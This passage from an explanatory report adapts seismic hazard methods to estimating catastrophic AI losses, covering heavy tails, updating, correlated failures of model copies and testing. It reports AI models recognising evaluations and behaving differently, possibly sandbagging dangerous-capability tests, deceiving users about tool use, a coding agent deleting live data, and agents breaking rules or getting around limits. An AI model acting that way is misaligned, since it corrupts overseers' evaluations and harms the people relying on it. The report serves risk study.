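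The two sides are largely answering different questions. Someone betting on a single toss should use 54% in both cases, and someone who wants next year's chance of a $10 billion loss should use the mean of 0.0074. Someone testing the tree against data needs the separate branches, because after 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, a tester who knew only the mean would reject the analysis even though it included the right coin. The median is useful for describing the middle of the tree, but a decision-maker who relies on it ignores a 20% chance that the rate is 16 times higher.

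An analyst should therefore publish the mean, median and other percentiles together. For losses of at least $10 billion, the illustrative tree has a 10th percentile of 0.00006, a median of 0.002, a mean of 0.0074 and a 90th percentile of 0.032. These figures show that most of the weight is on rates well below the mean and that most of the estimated risk comes from a minority view.

The three branches have return periods of about 32, 500 and 15,800 years. Their combined return period is 136 years, which is one divided by the weighted average of their annual rates. Averaging the return periods directly gives 5,000 years instead, because the most optimistic branch dominates that average. Although the most pessimistic branch dominates the average rate, only that rate gives the chance of a loss next year.

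### Adding a scenario from a chain of events

In the earlier example of a chain of events, the hypothetical attack on a power grid caused losses above $10 billion at a rate of 0.0025 a year. On two of the three branches, the rate for all losses above $10 billion combined is lower than that. If grid attacks count as failures of AI agents under the analyst's definition, either the chain overstates their rate or those two branches are too low.

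If she trusts the chain and thinks the eight past incidents hold no information about such attacks, she can treat the attacks as a separate source and add their rate to every branch, as Cornell did with faults. The mean rises from 0.0074 to 0.0099, and the median more than doubles, from 0.002 to 0.0045. The branch with the lightest tail rises fortyfold, because that tail was fitted to ordinary incidents and gave almost no probability to a different kind of disaster. But she would be double-counting if her exponents came from cyber losses that already included attacks on infrastructure.

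### When the average loss has no limit

On the lightest branch, the average annual loss (the area under the curve) is $60 million. On the other two branches, it is infinite, because a power law with an exponent of 1 or less falls too slowly for the area to be finite.

In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average loss per incident keeps growing as the record gets longer. It can't be literally true, since the world contains a finite amount of money. On the heaviest branch, the average grows because the largest loss in a century is typically about 46 times the largest in a decade, although there are only ten times as many incidents.

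*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) defends such models because they often fit the data better. It warns that capping the losses, the obvious remedy, can produce varying or misleading results. On the illustrative curve, the average annual loss depends heavily on the cap. If the analyst counts every loss above $100 billion as exactly $100 billion, the average over the three branches is about $0.5 billion a year. It rises to $1.1 billion with a cap of $1 trillion and to $2.7 billion with a cap of $10 trillion. None of the eight incidents helps her choose between the caps. She can still report the rate at each level of loss, because that rate stays finite.

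Such tails also create a more practical problem for insurers. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's total losses more predictable. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that this stops working if one loss can dwarf all the others, because each new policy then adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums. Trout's company insures AI risk and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument depends only on the shape of the tail.

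### Where the exponent can come from

The Hill estimator is a standard way to estimate α from data. The analyst picks a high threshold, divides each loss above it by the threshold, averages the natural logarithms of these ratios and divides 1 by that average. For losses of $20 million, $40 million and $80 million and a threshold of $10 million, the average logarithm is 1.39 and α is 0.72. Without the largest loss, α would be 0.96, and the estimated share of losses that exceed $10 billion would be about five times smaller. Chen and Wang suggest, as a rough rule, using the largest 1–5% of losses, so even eight usable values would require at least 160 incidents.

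Analysts have to borrow exponents from other fields because there have been so few AI losses. Chen and Wang collect published estimates, most of which are near or below 1.

| Type of loss | Estimated exponent |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 |
| Operational losses at banks, by line of business | 0.7–1.2 |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 |

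The illustrative branches at 0.6 and 1.5 are the two ends of the earthquake range. Cyber losses seem to be the closest analogue to AI losses, and they also have heavy tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that most cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 followed distributions with an infinite mean, whatever the business sector. An analyst who relied only on cyber losses would have to give the heaviest branch a weight far above 0.2.

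In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied the most extreme cyber events. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit more than one organisation, and found over 150, including four that caused around $1 billion or more in economic losses. They ranked the events by number of victims because deductibles and policy limits make insurance payments a poor measure of a large event's size. A power law with an exponent of 0.74 fitted well, which means an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

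They then extrapolated to an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, the 2023 attacks on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software. The average return period across 10,000 refitted curves was 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Because this is an average of return periods and not of annual rates, the average annual rate must be higher than one in 206.

Henderson and colleagues' check against history is not very reassuring either. Their curves imply an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, there have been nine events that large since 1998. They reply that 82% of the losses in the historical list fell between 1998 and 2004, and that the number of victims is an imprecise guide to cost. Both points are fair, but they show how much a forecast depends on the choice of period and measure. A lognormal curve, which predicts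 fewer giant events, fits their data at least as well as the power law.

Anyone borrowing an exponent should also check whether it is for density or exceedance. Henderson and colleagues give 1.74 for the density, the curve that shows how likely each exact size is, and the exponent for exceedance is one less. They confuse the two in one step, printing 10^(−1.74) where their answer requires 10^(−0.74). Using 1.74 in the illustrative curve would make the rate of $10 billion losses 1,000 times too low.

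### Lookalike distributions

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes two ways of adapting a distribution from another field. The first is to keep the borrowed distribution for most cases and add a small probability, ε, of a loss from a much heavier tail. The second is to start with the distribution for the process that AI replaces, then refit it as data on the AI system arrive.

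Perrier demonstrates the idea on an invented delivery business. In one simulation, switching every stage to AI lowers the average cost from 13.0 to 11.8 units but raises the average cost of the worst 5% of cases from 50 to 63. Perrier built the heavier tail into the AI version, so the result illustrates how AI could improve ordinary performance while making disasters worse, but it isn't evidence that AI does so. He suggests that experts choose ε, so the method mainly changes the question they answer.

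The refitting method corrects the middle of a distribution better than the tail, since the early data will probably include none of the rarest failures. There is also a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) links them to abrupt jumps in how an AI system behaves. But an insurer can't use a theory of this kind to choose between 0.6 and 1.5.

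### What makes a poor comparison class

A comparison class is the set of past events that an analyst treats as similar to the one she is estimating. A class can be a poor match because its losses had a limit that AI losses wouldn't have. A bank's operational losses can't greatly exceed what the bank is worth, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could hit thousands of companies at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A class of accidents that each affected one company would leave out very large losses of this kind.

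Data collection can also bias the estimated exponent. Large losses are more likely to make the news, so a public database may be missing many small ones. If the chance of a loss being reported grew as the 0.2 power of its size, a true exponent of 1.0 would look like 0.8. Insurance payment data have the opposite problem, because policy limits cut off the largest losses.

Measuring something other than loss, such as the number of victims, causes similar trouble. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as a data breach gets bigger. If total loss grew only as the number of victims to the power 0.8, an exponent of 0.74 for victims would become 0.74 / 0.8, or about 0.93, for losses.

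Borrowing a severity distribution from other kinds of failure is easier to defend than borrowing a frequency. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses records of cyber and software losses to check that its range of severities is plausible, but does not use them to estimate how often AI agents will cause insurance claims. A corrupted payment system may cost about the same whether a person or an agent corrupted it, but the number of such failures depends on how many agents are running and how reliable they are.

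The severity of incidents may also change over time. Trout and colleagues report an analysis by Trout's company in which AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more expensive. In 2022, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in an AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues call their incident data too noisy for strong conclusions, and a few lawsuits don't establish a trend, but an analyst who relied on the losses of 2022 would have underestimated the probability of very large losses.

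### Updating the curve

Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models as test results and incidents come in. For a single point on the curve, an analyst can use the gamma prior introduced earlier, which works like a past record. Suppose an expert puts the rate of losses of at least $10 billion at 0.01 a year, and the analyst gives this belief the weight of half an event in 50 years. If one such loss occurs in the next year, the estimate becomes

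(0.5 + 1) / (50 + 1) = 0.029 a year.

If a year passes without an event, the estimate falls by 2%, to 0.5 / 51, or 0.0098. One event would almost triple the estimate. It would take 50 years without an event to halve it.

The weight given to the expert's belief matters as much as its mean. If the analyst had treated the belief as equivalent to five events in 500 years, the mean would still be 0.01, but one event would only raise it to 0.012. She can choose between these priors by asking the expert for a 90% range. Half an event in 50 years corresponds to a range of about 0.00004 to 0.038, which suits someone who is very unsure. An expert who gives a range of 0.004 to 0.018 is claiming to know about as much as 500 years of records would show.

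To update the logic tree, the analyst multiplies each branch's weight by the probability of the observed outcome under that branch, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A single $10 billion loss in the next year would raise the weight of the heaviest tail from 20% to 86% and the mean rate from 0.0074 to 0.027. The new mean is close to the result from the expert's prior, although the two calculations have different starting points.

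The sizes of small incidents are also evidence about the tail. Suppose the analyst set her weights before looking at what the eight incidents had cost, and then found that none had reached $100 million. The probability of that result is 10% under the heaviest tail, 43% under the middle one and 77% under the lightest. Updating on it lowers the heaviest tail's weight from 20% to about 4%, and the mean rate of $10 billion losses from 0.0074 to 0.0023.

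Eight modest incidents would thus reduce the estimate far more than a year without a huge loss would, but only if one power law covers the whole range from $10 million to $10 billion. Otherwise, the analyst should leave the estimate for the rarest losses unchanged.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A logic tree covers only the alternatives that someone thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is really the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability is

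P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a developer's analysis gives an annual probability of 10⁻⁶. If there is a 10⁻³ chance that the analysis is wrong, and the risk is 10⁻² if it is, the total is

10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The total is 11 times the developer's figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Even if the analysis had given a probability of zero, the total would still be 10⁻⁵.

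A 10⁻³ chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

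Trout and colleagues write that insurers once put the rate of serious nuclear reactor incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found that only the insurers' estimate had the right order of magnitude.

Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis of a particle collider in New York used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a later collider. A figure that small mostly reflects how much the person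 giving it trusts the theory.

### Are the extra terms just guesses?

The 10⁻³ and the 10⁻² are guesses, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to have accurate values for either. One could object that this makes the corrected figure less scientific than the original. The table shows how much the total depends on these two values when the analysis itself gives 10⁻⁶.

| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Total if the risk is then 10⁻² | Total if the risk is then 10⁻⁴ |
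|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The totals differ by a factor of 100, so the objection is right that 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is not a precise result. But leaving the terms out is also a guess, because it sets their product to zero. To defend 10⁻⁶, the developer has to argue that the product is well below 10⁻⁶, which is a strong claim about the reliability of the analysis. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues similarly that in risk management generally, when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better.

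The risk if the analysis is wrong is the harder of the two to estimate. One starting point is what a reasonable person would have believed without the analysis. If that was the expert's 0.01 a year, and the flaw makes the analysis worthless, the estimate goes back to 0.01. Many flaws are less serious. For example, physicists had argued that the New York collider was safe because the Earth had survived similar natural collisions, but they hadn't allowed for the fact that nobody would have survived to record a different outcome. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected argument gave a limit of 10⁻¹² a year. The original conclusion held despite the flaw, so 0.01 may be much too high for many errors.

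Critics also worry that this reasoning could make anything look dangerous, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That answer doesn't apply to a system that could plausibly cause the harm in question.

The correction matters only for very small probabilities. It makes a large difference to a developer's claim of a one-in-a-million risk, but the same two guesses would add only 0.00001 to the illustrative curve's mean rate of 0.0074. Adjusting one weight would change that mean far more.

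Such a developer can reduce the extra term by finding a second argument for the same conclusion. If two independent analyses each have a 10⁻³ chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 10⁻⁶, and the extra term shrinks from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. But if there is a 10⁻⁴ chance that they share a flaw, perhaps because both rely on the same test results, the extra term is still about 10⁻⁶, as large as the risk the developer calculated.

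## What changes when the hazard is a learned system

Cornell's sum works well for earthquakes because faults change slowly, mostly rupture independently, and behave the same whether or not anyone is measuring them. None of these properties is safe to assume for an AI model, and any that fails would change the exceedance curve differently.

### A rate that changes within months

The rate of severe AI failures depends on how much people use the models and how likely each use is to cause such a failure, and both change often. OpenAI alone deployed four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

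By Cornell's formula for a changing rate, the chance of at least one event in a period is

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t) dt),

where λ(t) is the rate at time t and its integral is the expected number of events. Suppose the rate is 0.001 a year today and grows eightfold every year. The expected number of events over the next T years is then 0.001 × (8^T − 1) / ln 8.

| Period from today | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
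|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0034 | 0.34% |
| Two years | 0.030 | 3.0% |
| Three years | 0.25 | 22% |

Today's rate corresponds to a return period of 1,000 years. If that rate stayed constant, the three-year risk would be 0.3%.

Eightfold growth in the failure rate could mean that use grows fourfold while failures per use double. If use grew fourfold every year but developers halved failures per use each year, the rate would only double annually, and the three-year risk would be 1%.

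Growth also makes a clean record less reassuring. After four years without a failure, the rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.75 a year. If the rate has been growing eightfold a year, the upper bound on today's rate is about 6.2 a year, because the risk was far lower for most of those four years. If that growth continues, the next four months will carry as much risk as the entire past.

Capability trends are good evidence that the rate of catastrophic failure is changing, but they don't show how fast. A better model may make fewer mistakes in ordinary use and still give an attacker more help, so some failures can become rarer while others become more common. Progress may also have little effect on a risk until a model can do the one hard step needed to cause the harm. An analyst who uses a benchmark score's growth rate in λ(t) assumes that catastrophes become more frequent at the same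 rate as scores rise, which nobody has shown.

Failure rates can drift even while one model is in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a team at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted system prompts and other settings during this period, so the drift has several possible causes.

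A partial remedy is to give each estimate an expiry date. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that a reliability claim state which version of the service and which conditions of use it covers, and which changes would trigger a new assessment. The version includes the system prompt, the filters and the software that routes queries, as well as the model's weights. A short lifetime also limits the error from misjudging the growth rate. In the example above, ignoring growth makes a forecast for the next year too low by 70%, but a forecast for the next three months too low by only about 25%.

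### What carries over to a new version

When a developer replaces a model, the analyst must decide how much of the old evidence to keep. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the most direct way to reuse it, replaying old logs. They fed the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged runs back into the original model, and it reproduced every run. A new model reproduced none, so an analyst could not tell from the logs alone how much harm the new model would do.

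This test is strict, since a new model fails it even by choosing a different but equally harmless command. It also covers only small open-weight models. Old logs might still give a fair estimate of how often a new model will fail, even if we can't use them to predict any particular run.

Williams and colleagues found some support for that. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in real use, they forecast its rate for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing the last reply and having GPT-5.4 write a new one. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

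One forecast was about 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. The team traces most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce. All of these behaviours are common enough to count, but the rate of a rare failure could change just as much between versions without anyone noticing.

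For failures too rare to count, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to systems that receive updates. The analyst also states how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the earlier example, an analyst who was 90% sure that an AI system failed no more than 10⁻⁶ times a year needed about 7,500 failure-free system-years to be 95% sure that the rate was below 10⁻⁴. If the old version has just completed those system-years, the method gives the following requirements for making the same claim about the new version.

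| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further failure-free system-years needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 2,100 |
| 90% | 12,700 |
| 80% | 19,300 |

At 90% or 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the analyst had a strong reason to think that the old version met the 10⁻⁶ goal but has only a weaker belief that the update did no harm. The worst case that fits her beliefs is that the old version was almost perfect and the update spoiled it. More clean years for the old version do nothing to rule that out. At 80% confidence, a long enough record for the old version even increases the testing that the new one needs.

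*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a milder change, in which a self-driving car goes from winter into summer but the car itself stays the same. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence.

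Another approach is to estimate the change instead of the new rate:

λ_new = c × λ_old,

where experts supply a range for c. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) favours this because feeding old data straight into Bayes' theorem makes the new estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose the analyst knows the old rate to within a factor of 2, and experts think that the update could have changed it by a factor of 10 in either direction. If the two errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale as √(0.30² + 1²) = 1.04, which makes the new rate uncertain by a factor of 11. Knowing the old rate perfectly would only reduce that to 10.

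A developer can also limit exposure while gathering evidence about the new version. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme for self-driving cars in which the company expands deployment in stages, as failure-free driving strengthens a conservative forecast for the next stage. This limits the damage from an update that fails early, but it offers little protection against a flaw that shows up once in a thousand years of use, because the flaw probably won't appear during any of the stages.

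### Copies that share a flaw

Every copy of a model has the same trained weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing this year. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the agents fail independently. If they do, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If they always fail together, that chance is only 0.1%, but any failure would involve all 1,000 agents.

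*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model for cases in between. With probability ρ, all the agents have the same outcome, and otherwise they succeed or fail independently. In the middle column below, ρ is 0.1.

| | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | Perfectly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least 1 fails | 63% | 57% | 0.1% |
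| Chance that at least 10 fail | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A correlation of 0.1 barely changes how often the company sees a failure, so it would be hard to notice in ordinary records. But it raises the chance that every agent fails from practically zero to 1 in 10,000. If each failure costs $10 million, the average annual loss is $10 million in all three columns, while the annual probability of a $10 billion loss is practically zero, 0.0001 or 0.001. Simultaneous failures may also cost more than the same number of separate failures. For example, a hospital whose scheduling agent fails can send patients to other hospitals, unless they use the same agent and it has failed there too.

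Bouke gives bounds that hold however the agents' failures depend on each other. If each of N agents has a chance F of escaping its limits, the chance that at least one does is between F and the smaller of 1 and N × F. For the 1,000 agents, that is from 0.1% to 100%. The upper end would require failures that never coincide, so that exactly one agent fails every year. He recommends using the figure that assumes independence only if someone has established that the failures are independent or designed the system to ensure it.

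A range from 0.1% to 100% is too wide to be much help, but the probability that many agents fail together has a tighter limit. Because the expected number of failures is one, the probability that at least k agents fail is at most 1/k. The probability that at least 100 agents fail is therefore at most 1%, however their failures are correlated.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Their simplest common-cause model, the beta-factor model, assigns a share β of each component's failure probability to causes that disable every component of that type, and treats the rest as independent. Suppose each emergency generator fails 1% of the time and β is 0.1. The chance that two generators both fail is

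0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108,

about 11 times the 0.0001 that independence would give. A third generator only reduces it to 0.00100, because it does nothing about the shared causes. More detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, use separate shares for failures of exactly two components, exactly three and so on. Analysts estimate those shares by pooling failure records from many plants.

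Nobody has pooled records like these for AI agents, but recent experiments suggest that β could be large. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If the two fail equally often, about 95% of each agent's failures coincide with a failure by the other.

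Overlap in failures matters when a company uses one copy of a model to check another. If each copy fails in 10% of missions, both would fail in about 9.5% with the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, rather than the 1% the company might expect.

Models' errors overlap partly because some tasks are hard for any model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied how language models misread their teammates in the cooperative card game Hanabi. The difficulty of reading particular teammates would by itself make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. Using a mixture of models removed the extra joint errors that come from sharing a model, but not those that come from shared difficulty.

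Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise found that replacing one agent with a different model weakened the link, but choosing that model from a different company made no further measurable difference. Even in a very large mixture, all the models can fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found 17 mathematics problems out of 330 (5.2%) that all 67 models got wrong. A statistical model that accounted for the link between each pair of models predicted only 2.6%. With so few such problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but if the models failed independently, there would be practically none.

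Agents can also fail together because they share a workspace. Zhao, Xu and colleagues had one agent start a task and a second copy continue from the files the first had left. Both copies broke the rules four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In a clean workspace, the second copy had a harm rate of 17.8%, well above the 11.5% in the actual relay. Starting it from the first agent's saved files gave a rate of about 12%.

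The best remedy is to test agents together, in the arrangement the company will use. Without joint tests, nobody can guarantee that a chain of four agents that each succeed 75% of the time will ever succeed, because exactly one agent might fail in every run. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest success rate that fits the measured joint results. For one chain of four agents, adding more joint measurements raised this guaranteed rate from 25% to 41%. Catastrophic joint failures will be too rare to measure this way, so analysts will have to extrapolate β from milder ones.

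### Tests that a model can recognise

Language models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models could sort 746 records into tests and real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For each of the three companies whose closed models were compared, the newest model scored highest.

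Williams and colleagues found an even wider gap using OpenAI's own material. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but it classified only 5.4% of real conversations that way.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, which neither of these measurements shows. Other experiments suggest that awareness can change behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, and found that the bias fell sharply in almost all of the models when a note said that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Zhao, Xu and colleagues told an agent that a monitor might block its actions, and it gave up more often than predicted from logs of uninformed agents. An explicit notice is a stronger cue than a model's own suspicion, so these results don't measure how much awareness distorts an ordinary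 test.

Test results can overstate or understate the risk. A model may behave well because it predicts that its actions will be checked, or take a harmful action because it treats everything in the simulation as unreal. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind won't correct the estimate of how often it causes harm. In an extreme case, a model might cause harm in 1 of every 1,000 conversations it considers real and never in one it considers a test. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will cause harm in 1 of every 100,000 tests but 95 of every 100,000 real conversations.

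| Tests run | Harmful results expected | 95% range for the rate per 100,000 | Real rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 95 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 95 |

The larger test gives a much narrower range around the same wrong answer. The range accounts only for random sampling error, not for the systematic difference between tests and real use. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a similar result for dependence between agents. If an analyst fits the wrong model of how failures are related, with enough data the confidence bound ends up above the true reliability and stays there.

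More realistic tests help, though they can still miss very rare failures. When Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified them as tests about as rarely as it did real use, with the two rates within a factor of 2.6. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. When another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task, it at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could use the original conversation, the matching code and past tool responses.

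Developers can also check whether a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, compares how often this happens in safety tests and in real traffic. A large difference suggests that the tests are unrealistic. But the report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, so a small difference doesn't prove that the model was unaware.

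An analyst who can't rule out a distortion can add it to the logic tree. For example, she might assign a 70% weight to the real rate equaling the test rate, 20% to its being ten times higher and 10% to its being 100 times higher. The mean rate is then 0.7 + 2 + 10 = 12.7 times the test rate. These weights are guesses, but omitting the distortion is also a guess, because it gives the distortion zero weight. The same applies to omitting the chance that an analysis is wrong.

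### Severity without a known maximum

A geological fault's size limits its largest earthquake, but nothing comparable limits the damage from an AI failure. That damage depends on the model's capabilities and on what people give it access to, such as bank accounts, laboratories or other companies' networks, and nobody knows how much either could grow.

A rise in severity shifts the curve to the right. On the illustrative curve in the previous section, the mean rate was 0.036 a year for losses of at least $1 billion and 0.0074 for losses of at least $10 billion. If every incident became ten times as expensive, today's $1 billion losses would become $10 billion losses, and the rate at $10 billion would rise almost fivefold to 0.036. The number of incidents wouldn't change, so a company that tracked only the count would miss the shift.

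Past losses are a poor guide to the largest possible loss once agents are given more access. If agents have only ever had access to accounts holding $1 million, none has lost $1 billion, and a curve fitted to past losses may drop steeply at large values for that reason alone. That curve no longer applies once a company gives the same agents access to its treasury.

Operators can cap the possible loss by limiting a system's access. Zhao, Xu and colleagues mention a company that separated its development databases from its live ones only after a coding agent had deleted live data. But limits set for each agent add up. If 1,000 copies with the same flaw can each spend $1 million without approval, together they can spend $1 billion.

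Limits can also fail, as several of the 2026 incidents showed. If a limit has a 5% chance of failing when an incident tests it, the curve beyond the limit drops to 5% of its former height instead of to zero. A limit of $1 billion would then cut the rate of $10 billion losses from 0.0074 to 0.00037. That large reduction depends on the 5% figure, and an agent capable enough to cause a $10 billion loss may also be better than average at getting around limits.

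### When people act on the estimate

An estimate of AI risk can change the hazard itself, whereas a seismic hazard map can change how people build but not how the ground shakes. Developers may respond to an estimate by delaying a release, adding safeguards or restricting access. Williams and colleagues intend their forecasts to inform decisions about whether to release a model.

Suppose an analyst estimates that releasing a model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe in the next year, and that new safeguards would reduce it to 0.2%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will add them. The overall probability is

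0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%.

If she reports only the 0.56%, the directors may decide that the risk is low enough to do without the safeguards, which would put it back at 2%. She should give the risk for each response as well as the average. An insurer needs the average to set a premium, while the directors need to compare 2% without the safeguards to 0.2% with them. If the company adds the safeguards and nothing happens that year, that isn't evidence that the 2% was too high.

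Low estimates can change behaviour too. A company that believes its model is safe may give it more users and wider access, both of which raise the rate of failure. Other companies may also respond. If one developer withdraws a model and its customers move to a rival's equally risky one, the risk to the public stays the same even though the developer's own risk has fallen.

Using estimated failure rates to decide which models to release can also bias the estimates for the released models. Imagine many models that each cause harm in 10 of every million conversations. Developers test each one on a million conversations and release it if they see no more than 10 harmful results. The released models will have averaged about 7.9 harmful results in their tests, even though their true rate is 10, because the models that happened to look worse were not released. Testing each model again after the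 decision to release it would remove this bias.

### What makes AI easier to study than an earthquake

In other ways, a trained model is much easier to study than a geological fault. Engineers can save the state of an AI agent's run, change one thing and continue from the same point, and they can do this thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun the 1906 San Francisco earthquake with a different building on the site. Engineers can also inspect the model's internal computations as it works.

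Zhao, Xu and colleagues used saved states to predict the effect of two new safeguards, each of which would refuse risky actions and let the agent try something else. They had logs of 7,200 runs without either safeguard, but couldn't tell from them what an agent would do after a refusal. So they restored the saved state at each point where a safeguard would first have refused an action, and continued the run from there.

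| Share of runs in which the agent breaks the rules | Logs alone | Logs and reruns | Live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | 24% to 35% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second safeguard | 10% to 45% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The company in the example would accept a safeguard only if the agent broke the rules in at most 25% of runs and still finished enough of its tasks. The logs alone weren't enough to decide on either safeguard. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live trial, which were to reject the first safeguard and accept the second. They needed about half as many calls to the agent as a live trial large enough to decide both cases reliably.

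Engineers can also attack an AI system's safeguards repeatedly to measure how often they fail, which would be impractical for nuclear engineers if each test risked a meltdown. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that attacks of that kind succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. Shared weights help here, because testing one copy provides evidence about all of them, and a developer that finds a flaw can fix every copy at once. Frequent releases also give forecasters more chances to learn from their mistakes. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, Williams and colleagues' simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that an older type of test also covers, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test.

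These advantages are greatest for failures that happen often. In the experiment with saved states, the agents broke the rules in 16% to 29% of live runs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues also prove that no number of reruns can reliably show that an agent meets a limit on its harm rate if restored runs could differ from live ones by more than the margin between the true rate and that limit. A difference of 1 in 1,000 would hardly have mattered for the two safeguards, but it would make a limit of one catastrophe per million runs impossible to verify.

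## Checking an estimate and comparing it with a limit

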